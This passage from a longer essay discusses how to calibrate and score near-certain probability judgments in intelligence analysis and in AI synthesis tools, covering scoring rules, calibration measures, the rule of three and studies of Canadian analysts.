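Ord and colleagues separate mistakes in the calculations from mistakes in the model and in the underlying theory, which better arithmetic can't fix. In 1954, an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out what lithium-7 would contribute. The designers understood the theory and had every reason to get the model right, given the stakes. In a synthesis tool, a calculation error might be a software bug, while a model error might be counting one source twice.

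One example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Before it started, physicists put the risk that it would create matter that would destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one mistake, which is over a million times the stated risk.

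The physicists' reasoning had a gap. They relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment by cosmic rays, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years. Their new estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, but the original figure was less reliable than its precision suggested.

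*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made by the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. The chance that the estimate itself is mistaken must be far greater.

People can sometimes justify a very small probability. If ten million people each buy one lottery ticket and Bob is one of them, his chance of winning is one in ten million. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* notes that the draw might be fixed, but that there is no more reason to think it is fixed for Bob than for anyone else. Allowing for that possibility therefore leaves his chance unchanged. We can be about 99.99999 percent confident that Bob will not win, which is well above the American cap.

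Independent arguments can also justify going closer to certainty. If two tools each have a 2 percent chance of a fault and the faults are unrelated, the chance that both are faulty is 0.04 percent. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for giving three separate arguments, each of which still supports the conclusion if the previous ones fail. Agreement between two intelligence tools would justify much less added confidence if they used the same reports or ran on the same language model.

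An analyst should also avoid counting the same doubt twice. If a tool's past claims at 99.99 percent have come true 9,999 times in 10,000, that record already includes the times the tool was faulty, so reducing the figure to allow for faults would make it too low. That allowance is for a tool that calculates 99.99 percent from its own model and has no such record.

### What a wrong answer costs

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, so that forecasters can compare their performance. Let p be the stated probability and y the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the two most familiar rules as penalties:

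Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = −ln(the probability given to what happened)

The log score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. Good Judgment Open adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so its worst score is 2.

| Stated probability | Brier if it happens | Brier if it does not | Log if it happens | Log if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
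| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast made at 100 percent only slightly more than one made at 99 percent (1.0 compared with 0.98). Under the log score, however, the penalty at 100 percent is infinite, so no number of later successes can bring the average back down.

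Both rules nevertheless reward honest reports. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, introduced his score in 1950, looking for one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel put it. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters who want the lowest expected penalty can get it only by reporting exactly what they believe. For the Brier score, this takes one line of algebra. Suppose an analyst believes that the probability is q but reports p. The analyst expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, which comes to:

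expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The analyst cannot change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

For the log score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This penalty falls as p rises toward q and grows once p passes q, so the minimum is again at p = q. An analyst who believes an event is 90 percent likely can expect a log penalty of 0.33 from saying 90 percent, 0.47 from saying 99 percent, and an infinite penalty from saying 100 percent.

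Some reasonable-looking scores instead reward false certainty. Suppose an agency penalized its analysts by the absolute difference between p and y, without squaring it. An analyst who believed 60 percent would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60 but only 0.40 for saying 100. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a linear score like this is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

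Under either rule, however, someone who is certain that an event will happen gets the best expected score by forecasting 1. The rules discourage claiming certainty without having it, and the Brier score does so only slightly. An analyst who believes 99 percent but reports 100 expects a Brier penalty of 0.0100 instead of 0.0099. Whether anyone should be certain in the first place depends on the earlier arguments about learning and faulty reasoning.

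The choice between the Brier and log scores can decide which forecaster ranks higher. If 999 of 1,000 events happen, a forecaster who says 100 percent every time gets an average Brier score of 0.001, which is better than the 0.0034 for one who says 95 percent every time. Under the log score, the second forecaster gets 0.054 and the first gets an infinite penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule should depend on what the forecasts are for.

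Gneiting and Raftery describe a way to choose between the Brier and log scores. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £50 million, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 2 percent. Other decisions have other thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, while the log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50 percent and about 101 at 1 percent. The log score is therefore more suitable for warning of rare disasters, where a decision-maker might act on a 1 percent chance and needs to know whether the chance is 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The Brier score is more practical if forecasters occasionally give a 0 or 100.

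### Does everything possible deserve some probability?

Philosophers have debated a much more general rule than Cromwell's, called regularity, under which anything possible should have a probability above 0. Only contradictions would then get 0, and only statements that must be true, such as "it will rain or it will not", would get 1.

Abner Shimony, a physicist and philosopher, defended the idea in 1955 with an argument about bets. An analyst who gives a border attack a probability of 0 considers a promise to pay £1 if it happens worthless, and so should be willing to make that promise for free. The analyst cannot gain from the deal and will lose £1 if the attack comes. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes Shimony's term for such betting rates, "strictly incoherent", which means that someone can choose the stakes so that the bettor can at best break even and in some possible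 case loses.

*The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) calls Shimony's argument an "almost-Dutch Book" argument. In a real Dutch book, the bettor loses money whatever happens, which is hard to defend. Shimony's bettor loses only if something happens that the bettor gave zero probability. People who are certain that there will be no attack have no reason to care about what they would lose if one happened, so the argument will mostly persuade those who already doubt that they should be certain.

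The philosopher David Lewis based his argument on learning instead. Someone who starts with a probability of 0 for a claim that could be true and then follows Bayes' rule will never believe it, whatever the evidence, and Lewis thought no reasonable person would start out that way. This is a better argument, but it depends on the assumption that Bayes' rule is the only way to change one's mind.

Yudkowsky wants to exclude 0 and 1 from the probabilities, much as infinity is excluded from the integers. Even the claim that a die will show a number from 1 to 6 is not completely certain, since the die could land on its edge or be hit by a meteor. But Yudkowsky admits that this would mean rederiving theorems that assume the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1. Adding "something else happens" to the list doesn't avoid this, because the full list then has a probability of 1 again. The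 standard axioms, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, give every logical truth a probability of 1. Joyce (2009) states the rules without those numbers, requiring only that every degree of belief lie between those for a contradiction and a logical truth. On that formulation, 0 and 1 are just labels for the two ends of the scale, which a theory of probability still needs.

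Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* mentions that some people would extend Cromwell's rule to logical facts. Lindley exempts "accurate" calculations from the rule, but people and computers make mistakes in calculations, as Ord and colleagues show. Someone who has worked out the millionth digit of π once by hand should not be certain of the answer, even though the digit has only one possible value.

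Regularity has a more serious problem when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose a dart is certain to hit a board and is equally likely to land on any point. If every point had the same positive probability, however small, the probabilities of enough points would add up to more than 1. Each point must therefore have a probability of 0, even though the dart will land on one of them. Some defenders of regularity respond by giving each point an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction.

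The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not help. His example is a fair coin tossed forever, where h is the probability that every toss comes up heads. The tosses from the second one onwards are also an endless series of fair tosses, so the probability that they all come up heads should also be h. But getting heads every time also requires heads on the first toss, so h must equal half of h. Only zero equals half of itself, so h cannot be an infinitesimal. The weak point is the assumption that the two series must have the same probability, which a defender of infinitesimals could deny. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows that anyone who denies it must accept that rotating or shifting a set of outcomes, without changing its shape or size, can change its probability.

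In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012), the philosopher Alan Hájek rejects the usual defences of regularity and argues that it conflicts with the standard Bayesian theory of rational action. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, he proves that every assignment of probabilities gives some genuine possibility zero, an infinitesimal, a vague probability or no probability at all. Regularity rules out zero, so its defenders must accept at least one of the other three.

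Cases with infinitely many possible outcomes matter little to an intelligence service. An analyst might be asked for the probability that a missile will land within 100 metres of a point, which is positive, but would not be asked for the probability that it will land exactly on that point. Lindley had already restricted Cromwell's rule to quantities with a finite number of values. For continuous quantities, he asked only that no range of values be given zero probability.

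Williamson's other objection is harder to avoid. He holds that a person's evidence is everything the person knows, and that evidence has a probability of 1 because it completely supports itself. On this view, Kent's officer, who knows that the runway is there, could give that fact a probability of 1. The officer could still revise that probability later, because people can lose knowledge. If the photographs turned out to be forgeries, the runway's existence would no longer be part of the officer's evidence.

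Bayes' rule makes zeros so dangerous, but it also produces a new certainty every time someone uses it. Someone who uses it to take account of a report treats the report's content as certain from then on. Lindley's own axioms likewise give whatever is already known a probability of 1.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, had a way round this. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, notes that the ordinary method is right only for people who now fully believe the evidence. When they do not, his alternative averages over the possibilities. Suppose a photo interpreter is 80 percent sure that the aircraft on an airfield are bombers. If they are, the field is military with a probability of 95 percent, and if not, 30 percent:

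0.95 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.82

An analyst who treated the bombers as a fact would have said 95 percent. The calculation has the same form as the one for a faulty tool, except that the doubt is about the evidence rather than the argument. It shows that people can learn without becoming certain of anything, which answers the claim that evidence must have a probability of 1. But Jeffrey's method does not explain where the 80 percent comes from, and a follower of Williamson can reply that the interpreter at least knows what the photograph looks like. The method also cannot raise a probability of zero, because if both the 95 and the 30 were 0, the answer would be 0 too.

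Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but Jeffrey's method suits a synthesis tool whichever side is right. Intelligence reports are sometimes wrong or fabricated, so a tool that treats each one as certain will be too sure of its conclusions.

### Where should a tool stop?

An intelligence tool should not store a 0 or a 1 for any factual claim that later evidence might overturn. It should also allow for faults in its sources and its own reasoning before it reports a very high figure. If its managers use the log score, they must either prohibit forecasts of 0 and 1 or accept that a single wrong one can make the average penalty infinite. These arguments do not set the limit at 99 percent, because Cromwell's rule also allows 99.9999 percent and the log penalty for a failed forecast is finite at both figures.

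The chance of faulty reasoning limits how high a tool's probabilities should go, but the limit depends on the tool and the question. If even a tool's most confident claims have a chance f of resting on faulty reasoning, and the event would happen with probability r in those cases, the overall probability can be no higher than 1 − f(1 − r). With r at 60 percent, the limit is 96 percent for a tool that is faulty one time in ten and 99.96 percent for one that is faulty one time in a thousand. The limit would be exactly 99 percent for a tool that is faulty one time in forty, but nobody has shown that the CIA's software or its analysts have that fault rate.

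A fixed minimum probability can break the rules of probability. Suppose a tool has to work out which of 150 airfields a missing aircraft landed at. The probabilities must add up to 100 percent, but if the tool gave each airfield at least 1 percent, they would add up to at least 150 percent.

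## How is a probability checked against what happened?

To check its probabilities, an agency needs a record of many forecasts and their outcomes. Someone writes a question that events can answer, files a forecast before anyone knows the answer, and later records whether the event happened. A scorer then groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares each group with how often its events happened. This arithmetic is easy, but the earlier steps are harder, especially in intelligence, and so is collecting enough forecasts to test a claim of 99 percent.

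### Writing the question and coding the answer

Intelligence reports rarely make forecasts that can be checked against events. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 American reports with an internal prediction market, where intelligence staff trade points on what will happen. They give a fictional passage, similar to the real ones, which assesses "with moderate confidence" that Country X will be more at risk of widespread internal violence in the next year and adds that Group 1 might confront Group 2's militia. It is hard to think of an event that would prove this passage wrong.

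Their replacement question asks whether the two groups will have a lethal confrontation before 1 January 2014. The answer is yes only if a major news source confirms a clash that kills at least 100 of the groups' members within a week, with at least 10 deaths on each side. This does not quite match the original claim, because Country X could fall apart in fighting between other groups and the answer would still be no. The organisation that had produced each report reviewed the wording, which reduces the risk of a mismatch but does not remove it.

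The forecaster then has to record a probability, with a date, because memory is unreliable. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political analysts remembered their own forecasts as 10 to 15 points closer to what happened than they had been. Someone who said 60 percent would probably remember saying at least 70 if the event occurred.

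Forecasting software may revise its probability every hour, so the scorer has to decide in advance which version counts. A tool that gave 60 percent in January and 99 percent the night before an invasion would look very accurate if only the last figure were recorded. To deal with this, Stastny and Lehner used the market's probability from the day each human reader submitted an estimate.

Whoever codes the outcome as 1 or 0 should not know the forecast, since knowing it might influence their judgment in close cases. Lehner and colleagues did not show the forecasts to the experts who judged what had happened. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored forecasts from the Canadian unit that used the 0/10 to 10/10 scale. They used two outside coders, who agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts they both coded.

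Mistakes in coding outcomes distort measured accuracy most near the ends of the scale. Suppose coders record the wrong outcome 2 percent of the time. A tool whose claims are right 99.9 percent of the time would then appear to be right only about 97.9 percent of the time. Collecting more forecasts would not correct this, because coders would still get 2 percent of the outcomes wrong.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

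Suppose an analyst has made 200 forecasts using only three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 88 | 88% | 7 points |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 50% | 0 points |
| 5% | 40 | 4 | 10% | 5 points |

A reliability diagram plots these groups as points, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Here the 95 percent point is below the diagonal and the 5 percent point is above it. Both are signs that the analyst was overconfident, in the first case that events would happen and in the second that they would not.

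Some points will fall off the diagonal by chance. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, therefore draw a consistency band around it, covering the results a calibrated forecaster would usually get. In the example, a calibrated analyst would expect 5 misses among the 100 forecasts at 95 percent, and would have 12 or more only about once in 230 such sets. Among the 40 forecasts at 5 percent, the same analyst would expect 2 events and would see 4 or more about one time in seven. The evidence of overconfidence is strong at the top of the scale and weak at the bottom.

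Grouping is simple when an analyst uses only three probabilities, but software may produce 0.9134 for one claim and 0.9172 for the next. Scorers usually sort such forecasts into bins, such as ten of equal width. Dimitriadis and colleagues binned one summer's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, and got very different diagrams from 9, 10 and 11 bins. Their alternative assumes that events never become less frequent as the stated probability rises. An algorithm sorts the forecasts by probability and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency drops, so the data determine the bins.

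Equal-width bins work especially badly for near-certain claims. A bin from 90 to 100 percent mixes claims that should fail one time in ten with claims that should almost never fail, so the bin's average could look good even if claims made at 99 percent failed far too often.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the whole diagram to one number. It is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group:

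ECE = (100 × 7 + 60 × 0 + 40 × 5) / 200 = 4.5 percentage points

AI researchers use ECE widely, treating a model's confidence in its answers as the stated probability, but developers seldom publish their models' ECE. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agency that builds a synthesis tool on one of these models would probably have to measure calibration for itself.

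A serious weakness of ECE is that a forecaster who knows only the overall rate of events can get a perfect score. In the example, 122 of the 200 events happened, or 61 percent. Someone who said 61 percent every time would have an ECE of zero, but a decision-maker could not use those forecasts to tell a likely attack from an unlikely one.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, penalises that sort of uninformative forecast. In 1973 Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed how to split it into three parts:

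Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

Let b be the share of all the events that happened, f the stated probability in a group, and o the share of events in that group that happened. Mandel and Barnes give the parts as:

- outcome variance = b(1 − b)
- discrimination = the average of (o − b)², weighted by group size
- calibration error = the average of (f − o)², weighted by group size

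For the 200 forecasts, b is 0.61, so the calculation is:

- outcome variance = 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.2379
- discrimination = (100 × 0.27² + 60 × 0.11² + 40 × 0.51²) / 200 = 0.0921
- calibration error = (100 × 0.07² + 60 × 0² + 40 × 0.05²) / 200 = 0.0030
- Brier score = 0.2379 − 0.0921 + 0.0030 = 0.1488

The outcome variance is the Brier score the analyst would have got by forecasting 61 percent every time. The analyst scored better by separating likely events from unlikely ones, and lost very little of that gain through poor calibration. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats forecasts as useful only if discrimination exceeds calibration error, as it does here by a wide margin.

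The calibration error is small even though the analyst had 12 misses at 95 percent instead of the expected 5. Saying 88 percent and 10 percent instead of 95 and 5 would have improved the Brier score only from 0.1488 to 0.1458, or about 2 percent, and the log score by about 5 percent. But a decision-maker who relied on the 95 percent claims might care a great deal about having more than twice the expected number of failures, so a good overall score is not enough to show that near-certain judgments are reliable.

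Discrimination can also mislead on its own. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes a forecaster who assigns a probability of 0 to everything that happens and 1 to everything that does not. This forecaster has the best possible discrimination because the forecasts perfectly separate the two kinds of event. But the calibration error and the Brier score are both 1, the worst possible.

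Brier scores can't be compared fairly between teams that work on different subjects. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) compares predicting a coin toss with predicting whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace. The best possible forecaster averages 0.25 on the coin and about 0.07 on the card (1/13 × 12/13), despite being equally skilled at both. Likewise, an analyst who covers a stable monarchy may get a better score than a more skilful colleague who covers a civil war.

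### Why the ends of the scale are the hardest to check

If an event forecast at 100 percent does not happen, the forecast was wrong, provided that the coder recorded the outcome correctly. One such failure does not refute a forecast of 95 percent, because that forecast allowed for a failure one time in twenty. Likewise, a single outcome could not refute Kent's 65 percent for Yugoslavia.

The failure still counts somewhat against the 95 percent forecast. Suppose a colleague had said 50 percent. The failure was ten times as likely on the colleague's figure as on the analyst's (50 percent compared with 5), so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds in favour of the colleague's figure by ten. That is substantial evidence, but enough successes elsewhere could outweigh it, which would be impossible if the analyst had said 100 percent.

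Kent's deputy Abbot Smith (1969) complained in *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates* that when an estimate said something would "probably" happen and it did not, senior readers called the estimate 100 percent wrong.

A success is much weaker evidence about a near-certain forecast than a failure is. If a tool gives an event a 99.9 percent chance and the event happens, that outcome would have been almost as likely if the right figure were 95. It takes a long run of successes to tell the two apart, and a rule from medical statistics helps estimate how long. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that an operation with no complications so far may still be risky. Under the rule of three, after n patients without a complication, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk is about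 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

To apply it to forecasts, let m be the rate at which a tool's near-certain claims fail. The chance of n independent claims without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives m ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. About 60 forecasts without a miss would therefore support a miss rate below 5 percent, which corresponds to the bottom of the American "almost certain" band (95 percent). It takes about 300 to support a rate below 1 percent, which corresponds to the top of that band (99 percent), about 3,000 to support 0.1 percent, and about three million to support one in a million.

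Even a tool with a low enough miss rate will often fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5 percent, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of making 300 forecasts without a miss. After one miss, it needs about 470 forecasts in total to support a rate below 1 percent.

Human analysts do not make this many near-certain forecasts. The 15 analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study made 1,514 usable forecasts in about six years, at every level of probability. At that pace, 3,000 forecasts would take about twelve years, even if all of them were near-certain. Stastny and Lehner sorted the 99 probabilities that readers inferred from the American reports into five bins, and only 5 were in the top bin, which began at 80 percent.

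Measured in percentage points, observed frequencies are more precise near the ends of the scale than in the middle. With 100 forecasts, luck typically moves the observed frequency by about 5 points at 50 percent but by only 1 point at 99 percent. However, decision-makers who act on near-certain forecasts need to know the ratio between the actual miss rate and the stated one. If a tool gave forecasts of 99.9 percent and was right 99 percent of the time, it would miss ten times as often as stated, but its expected calibration error (ECE) would be only 0.9 points, which looks excellent.

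### When forecasts stand or fall together

The rule of three assumes that forecasts are independent, and the consistency bands rest on a similar assumption. A synthesis tool might produce 3,000 forecasts in an afternoon, but if they are linked, they provide less evidence than 3,000 independent ones would. Suppose a tool makes 300 near-certain claims, ten about each of 30 countries, and all ten depend on that country's government staying in power. If the claims about each country all come true or all fail together, the tool has passed 30 tests rather than 300. The record then supports a miss rate below about 10 percent, not 1 percent. If the claims were less closely linked, the limit would fall somewhere between the two.

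Scorers can avoid the most obvious double counting by entering a repeated judgment only once, as Mandel and Barnes did. By the same logic, a hundred daily forecasts on one question do not count as a hundred separate tests.

An assumption shared by many forecasts is hard to spot in their track record. *How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (Marchio, 2016) describes Abbot Smith's 1958 review of more than 80 American estimates on the Soviet Union. Smith found that the most important mistakes all came from resistance to the idea of change in the Soviet bloc. Analysts failed to foresee the shift in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the 1956 upheavals in Eastern Europe and the Soviet move into the Middle East. Forecasts that assume little will change can do very well for years and then fail together, so a long run of successes in a quiet period is weak evidence of how well they will do in the next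 crisis.

### Vague claims and missing answers

Many intelligence judgments come without a number, so some scorers have tried to infer one from the text. Lehner and colleagues asked reviewers to read a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, which said that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence. Five reviewers took this to imply a 70 to 85 percent probability that outside actors would not be one, with an average of 79. Two experts then tried to judge whether the claim had come true. One said it was definitely false, and the other could not answer. The reviewers had agreed fairly well on the probability, but the outcome was hard to judge because nobody had defined "major driver".

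Reviewers do not always agree even on the probability. In Stastny and Lehner's study, at least two readers gave estimates for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. Averaging the readers' estimates also tends to remove near-certain forecasts from the record. If four readers take a passage to mean 100 percent and a fifth takes it to mean 60, the average is 92. This method can fairly test the accuracy of what a report conveyed, but it is not much use for testing whether an analyst was right to be 99 percent certain.

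Even a numerical forecast can be untestable if it has no deadline. *Assessing Assessments*, by Hetherington and Dear, gives the example of the terrorist threat level published by MI5, Britain's domestic security service. "Severe" meant that an attack was highly likely, which British defence intelligence defined as 75 to 85 percent, but MI5 didn't say over what period. The forecast was absurd if it covered one day and probably too low if it covered ten years.

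Some estimates can't be checked because the facts stay secret or the events never reach a clear outcome. American intelligence agencies reviewed their own estimates in nearly 150 "validity studies" between 1955 and 1962, and had to leave some judgments undecided. The new evidence on Soviet guided missiles, for instance, was too thin to show whether the estimates had been right. Later, in the 1970s, officials kept a running score of political forecasts for a year and then gave up, partly because half of the events never resolved, according to Marchio.

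Smith points out that some estimates can never be checked. Analysts may forecast how other countries would respond to an American action that the United States never takes. Or they may report that a foreign leader is in serious trouble, and if nothing happens, nobody learns whether the trouble was real. Other estimates are hard to judge even when the facts are clear. If an estimate predicts 500 missiles and the Soviets build 510, most people would call it a success, but it is hard to say how large the error must be before the estimate counts as a failure.

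Scorers can leave out the unclear cases or give them partial credit. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Of those, 1,943 had numbers and 1,562 had clear outcomes. After a few other exclusions, they scored 39 percent of the original judgments. As a check, they coded the unclear outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, which worsened the average Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090. This was reasonable, but it can't show how the forecasts would have scored if the true outcomes were known. The missing outcomes are also unlikely to be a random sample, given Kent's point about what states guard most closely.

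### Warnings that prevent the event

A warning can look wrong because it led someone to prevent the attack. Suppose analysts issue 100 warnings at 90 percent, and 90 attacks would follow if nobody did anything. The government acts on 40 of the warnings and prevents half of the 36 attacks that would have followed them. Only 72 attacks happen, so the analysts look badly overconfident. The problem is probably worst near the top of the scale, since a warning at 97 percent is much more likely to prompt action than one at 20 percent.

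Officials have thought that this happened in practice. A 1961 review of estimates on India found that some predictions may have been good when analysts made them but failed because American policy changed sharply afterwards, perhaps because of the estimate itself. A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. Helene Boatner, who ran the CIA's product evaluation staff, suggested in 1984 that American fears of a "missile gap" had led to a US buildup, which spurred the Soviets to build more.

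Lehner and colleagues object that this "paradox of warning" is a reason to collect data rather than give up on it. They suggest sorting forecasts by whether they clearly affected events, possibly affected them or clearly did not, and comparing the accuracy of each group. They found no sign of the paradox in the 144 forecasts they studied. But eight of their ten documents came from the commercial publishers Jane's and STRATFOR, and governments presumably act on such documents less often than on secret warnings from their own analysts.

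Analysts could instead state what will happen if the government does nothing. That makes the forecast clearer, but whenever the government acts, the forecast becomes another of Smith's untestable estimates. Only the warnings the government ignored remain testable, and it may have ignored them because they were less convincing.

### Easy questions

A forecaster can also earn a good record by answering questions that everyone would get right. Smith put the number of judgments in two decades of National Intelligence Estimates at 25,000 or more, most of them correct and "simply too easy". He thought scoring them all would be like judging a major league baseball team on its games against amateurs.

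Easy questions can hide failures on hard ones, even when a tool's overall calibration is perfect. Suppose a tool gives 99 percent to 1,000 claims. Nine hundred are easy, such as the claim that no border will vanish this year, and all of them come true. The other 100 are difficult, and 10 of them fail. Overall, exactly 99 percent of the claims come true, but the difficult ones, which are the ones a decision-maker needed help with, fail ten times as often as the 99 percent figure implied.

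Scoring the hard questions separately would expose this, as long as someone other than the forecaster decides which ones are hard. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest having independent analysts rate in advance how predictable each kind of event is. The ratings have to come before the outcome because once an event has happened, people tend to think they could have seen it coming.

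## How often are human analysts right when they are nearly certain?

The accuracy of nearly certain judgments depends on who makes them and under what conditions. In one Canadian intelligence unit, analysts were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. In a survey of military officers and civilian officials, more than a quarter of the answers they gave with complete certainty were wrong. Volunteers in a forecasting tournament fell in between, and were wrong 16 percent of the time when they claimed to be certain.

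### The cautious Canadians

The largest public record of working analysts comes from the Canadian unit that used the scale from 0/10 to 10/10. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 of the unit's analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. In one, the analysts thought it "very unlikely", or 1/10, that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. Customers saw only the words, and the numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports. Barnes had run the unit, which is a reason for some caution, but coders from outside the unit judged the outcomes.

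These forecasts explained 76 percent of the variance in outcomes, and 94 percent of them were on the right side of 50 percent. The analysts achieved this while rarely using the middle of the scale. They were still underconfident, since outcomes were on average 7.6 percentage points closer to certainty than the stated probabilities.

Mandel and Barnes then tested whether a simple rule could correct this. If f is the stated probability and t the corrected one, the rule is:

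t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

This is the same as raising the odds to the power a. Any value of a above 1 pushes probabilities towards 0 and 100 percent, and 2.2 fit the unit's forecasts best. With that value, an analyst's 9/10 goes from odds of 9:1 to about 126:1, or 99.2 percent. The unit's scale had no step at 99.2 percent, so Mandel and Barnes also tried moving each adjusted forecast to the nearest step on the scale. The table shows the upper half of the scale, and the lower half mirrors it.

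| Analyst's forecast | Corrected by the formula | Nearest step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5/10 | 50% | 5/10 |
| 6/10 | 71% | 7.5/10 |
| 7.5/10 | 92% | 9/10 |
| 9/10 | 99.2% | 10/10 |
| 10/10 | 100% | 10/10 |

The typical gap between forecasts and outcomes (the square root of the calibration error) fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2 with the formula and to 4.6 with the nearest steps.

The correction formula put the "9 out of 10" forecasts at 99.2 percent, almost exactly the American limit. The practical version of the correction turned them into certainties only because the scale had nothing between 90 and 100. The Canadian record is therefore a good argument against stopping at 90 percent but a weak one against stopping at 99. The remapping would also be dangerous under the log score, because a single failure among the forecasts raised to 10/10 would bring an infinite penalty.

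Mandel and Barnes do not discuss the forecasts of 0/10 and 10/10 separately, but their totals put a rough limit on how often such claims failed. After the remapping, the calibration error was 0.0021, so the squared gaps between forecast probability and observed frequency added up to only about 3.2 across all 1,514 forecasts. If 400 forecasts were at 10/10, for example, at most about 9 percent of them failed, since 400 × 0.09² is about 3.2. The real figure could be far lower, and this group mixes the original 9s with the original 10s, so the totals cannot establish whether analysts who claimed certainty were right 92 percent of the time or 99.9 percent.

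Some of the underconfidence may come from the scale. Mandel explains in Policy Options that "almost certain" counted as 90 percent. An analyst who was 97 percent sure and chose that phrase would have been recorded as 90 percent sure, and the only higher step was certainty. The scale can't explain all of the underconfidence, because the analysts were also too cautious further from its ends.

Mandel and Barnes advise other intelligence organisations not to make their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own record. They warn that a rule can fit one set of forecasts too closely, especially a small set, and then fail on others. They chose the value 2.2 using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, but with only one number to adjust and 1,514 forecasts, this probably overstated the improvement only slightly. Experienced customers may also already read a cautious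 unit's "likely" as "very likely". If the unit corrected its forecasts without telling them, they would correct them a second time.

A second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), came closer to testing near-certain judgments directly. Mandel and Barnes took 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports and could score 2,013 of them by translating verbal probabilities into numbers. These forecasts were again accurate and underconfident. Forecasts of 5 percent or less, or 95 percent or more, were about as well calibrated as the rest but worse at separating events that happened from events that did not.

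That result is odd, because forecasts with the most extreme probabilities should have had the best discrimination if analysts saved them for easy questions. The evidence for the cap is mixed. These analysts showed no sign of overconfidence near the ends of the scale, so they did not appear to need a limit, but their near-certain forecasts were not especially dependable either. Grouping forecasts from 95 to 100 percent also makes it hard to judge those above 99 percent.

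*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews about a decade of this Canadian research and adds new analyses. Forecasts were accurate and underconfident whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers to them. However, accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own interpretations of the verbal terms. Near-certain judgments probably lose accuracy this way too, since readers tend to take "almost certainly" as weaker than intended.

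### Answers given with complete certainty

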